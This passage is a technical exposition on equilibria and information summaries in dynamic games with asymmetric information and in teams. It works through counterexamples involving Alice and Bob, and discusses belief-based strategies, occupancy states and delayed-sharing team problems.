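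For example, suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies twice. In each round both show heads or tails, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they match and loses 1 to her otherwise. They see each other's first move, but both summaries are constant, which is mutually sufficient here. Alice picks at random between "heads twice" and "tails twice", while Bob picks one of the four sequences at random. Neither can gain by switching to another strategy without memory. But if Bob remembered the first round, he would know Alice's second move and win that round for certain. The mixed strategies are therefore not an equilibrium of the actual game.

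A behavioural strategy without memory would make Alice's two moves independent and so remove the correlation that Bob could exploit. The fixed-point argument above avoids this problem because its strategies randomize at each stage from the start.

### Behaviour after unexpected moves

A Bayes–Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what players would do after moves that never occur, so it can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Sequential equilibrium rules out these threats by assigning a value to each action after every history, including those that never occur, and allowing each player to use only the actions with the highest value. The values at histories that never occur are limits of the actions' true values along a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

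Tang and colleagues prove that unilaterally sufficient summaries also preserve all sequential-equilibrium payoffs, and that mutually sufficient ones guarantee that a sequential equilibrium on the summaries exists. The payoff result needs a separate proof because matching can change expected rewards after a particular history and leaves the strategy undefined at summaries that never occur. The proof therefore matches each strategy in the sequence that converges to the equilibrium, then takes the limit.

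Along this sequence, the replacement does not change any other player's decision problem. After every history and action of player $j$, the next history has the same probabilities and the reward has the same mean, because player $j$'s history gives no information about the details that player $i$ drops once $K^i$ is given. For player $i$, the value of each action depends only on $K^i$, so all the actions that the original strategy uses at histories with the same $K^i$ are optimal, and so is any mixture of them.

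The result fails for weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This concept requires players to act optimally given their beliefs, but it restricts beliefs only at histories that occur with positive probability. In a counterexample from Tang and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a private type, −1 or 1, from separate fair coin tosses. The game goes as follows:

- Bob chooses −1 or 1, and Alice sees his choice. Choosing −1 earns him 0.2 and costs Alice 1. Choosing 1 has no direct effect.
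- Both then pick −1, 0 or 1 at the same time. Alice earns 1 if she picks 0 or Bob's type, and Bob loses 1 if they pick the same number.

Alice's type affects no payoffs and reveals nothing about Bob, so at the second stage Bob's choice alone is unilaterally sufficient for her.

Suppose Bob chooses 1, then Alice picks 0 and Bob picks −1. The payoffs are 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. If Bob chose −1 instead, Alice would pick her own type with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Bob does not know her type, so he considers her equally likely to pick any of the three numbers. Whatever he picks, he expects $0.2 - \tfrac13 < 0$, so he does not deviate. Alice's response is optimal if she believes that Bob's type equals her own. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this odd belief because Bob never chooses −1.

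If Alice forgets her type, she has only one belief after Bob chooses −1. Picking −1 is then optimal only if she is certain that Bob's type is −1, and picking 1 only if she is certain that it is 1. She must therefore avoid at least one of the three numbers. Bob can pick that number and keep his 0.2, so in every equilibrium where she forgets her type, he chooses −1 and she earns at most 0 in total, which rules out the payoffs (1, 0).

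These payoffs are still Bayes–Nash equilibrium payoffs when Alice is forgetful, because she can threaten to pick each number with probability 1/3 even if doing so is not optimal. They were not sequential-equilibrium payoffs to begin with, because sequential equilibrium requires Alice to have the same belief about Bob whatever her own type.

### Summaries that depend on the strategies

Common-information beliefs often depend on the players' strategies, because actions can reveal private information. A player who acts on such a belief uses a summary that changes when any player's strategy changes, and in that case there may be no equilibrium.

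Tang and colleagues show this with another two-stage game. A number is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Alice sees it and either keeps it or flips its sign, and she earns a bonus $c$, between 0 and 1/3, for keeping it. Bob sees whether she kept or flipped the number, but not the number, and then chooses up or down. Alice also earns 2 if the final number is 1 and Bob chose up, 1 if it is −1 and Bob chose down, and nothing more otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

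The only Bayes–Nash equilibrium is this:

- Alice makes the final number 1 with probability 1/3, whichever number she starts with.
- Bob chooses up with probability $\tfrac13 - c$ if she kept the number and $\tfrac13 + c$ if she flipped it.

Bob believes the final number is 1 with probability 1/3 whether Alice keeps or flips her number. Up and down therefore give him the same expected loss, 2/3, so he is willing to randomize. His probabilities in the two cases must differ to offset Alice's bonus. With $c = 0.1$, they are 0.233 if she keeps the number and 0.433 if she flips it. If Alice starts with −1, she gets $0.1 + 0.767$ by keeping it and $2 \cdot 0.433$ by flipping it, both about 0.867. If she starts with 1, she gets about 0.567 either way.

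If Bob acts only on his belief, he must choose up equally often in both cases, because his belief is the same in both. He therefore cannot play his part in the only equilibrium, so no equilibrium based on beliefs exists. He could play that part if he acted on his memory of Alice's move instead.

The existence proof for mutually sufficient summaries does not apply here because it requires a fixed set of summary strategies, and this set changes with Alice's strategy. If she moved slightly away from her equilibrium probabilities, Bob's beliefs after a kept and a flipped number would generally differ, and he could respond differently to each. At the equilibrium, where he needs to tell the two cases apart, his beliefs are the same.

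Ouyang and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that equilibria based on common-information beliefs exist in their model. Tang and colleagues report that an example in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) refuted the conjecture. They leave open whether some other strategy-dependent summary guarantees that an equilibrium exists or preserves all equilibria.

There are positive results for particular classes of games. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) gives conditions under which there are equilibria based on its notion of "sufficient information". Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, study a principal who runs experiments on a system to influence another player's actions. The principal must truthfully announce each experiment and its result, and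 under this rule an equilibrium in belief-based strategies exists.

Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, address the dependence on strategies directly for two opponents in a linear-Gaussian system. Neither player sees the other's actions, so the error in each player's estimate of the hidden state depends on the other's strategy. Their algorithm computes approximate equilibria by alternating between a forward pass, which computes the estimates for given strategies, and a backward pass, which computes the strategies for given estimates. To keep the problem manageable, they allow only linear strategies and assume that each player uses its own estimate as its best guess of the opponent's estimate.

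### Teams

In a team, all members have the same reward. If every member's summary is unilaterally sufficient, replacing each member's strategy in turn with one that uses only their summary preserves the team's expected reward, whether or not the original strategies were optimal.

Garrido-Merchán describes how to turn a team problem into a problem for one agent, a fictitious coordinator who sees only what all members know. At each stage the coordinator gives every member a prescription, a rule for turning private information into an action. The equivalence lemma applies to the coordinator, but the matching strategy may randomize over joint prescriptions, in which case the members need a shared random draw. Suppose two members earn 1 if they press the same button, and the coordinator chooses the button according to the order of two public signals. A matching strategy that ignores the order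 tells both to press button 0 or both to press button 1, with some probability for each. If both instructions are equally likely and each member tosses a separate coin, they press different buttons half the time.

The designer's approach, described earlier for an agent with limited memory, also works for teams. *On Markov Policies For Decentralized POMDPs* (Dibangoye, 2018) applies it to teams whose members act only on their latest observations. Its planner tracks the occupancy state, the joint probability distribution of the hidden state and those observations.

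The occupancy state depends on the strategies, but this isn't a problem in a team, because the planner chooses all the strategies and no member has to compute the occupancy state during play. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) extends occupancy states to games between two opponents.

Team members may also share their observations and actions after a delay. Charalambous and Stavrou, in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, recount that Witsenhausen proposed a summary for such teams. It works when the delay is one stage, but Varaiya and Walrand found a counterexample with a delay of two. Charalambous and Stavrou instead fix the other members' strategies and give each member an information state about the hidden state and the others' private information. That information state does not depend on the member's own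 strategy.

The method characterizes strategies that no team member can improve alone, but these may not be the best for the team. For example, if two members earn 1 when both choose 0, 2 when both choose 1, and nothing otherwise, then once both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone.
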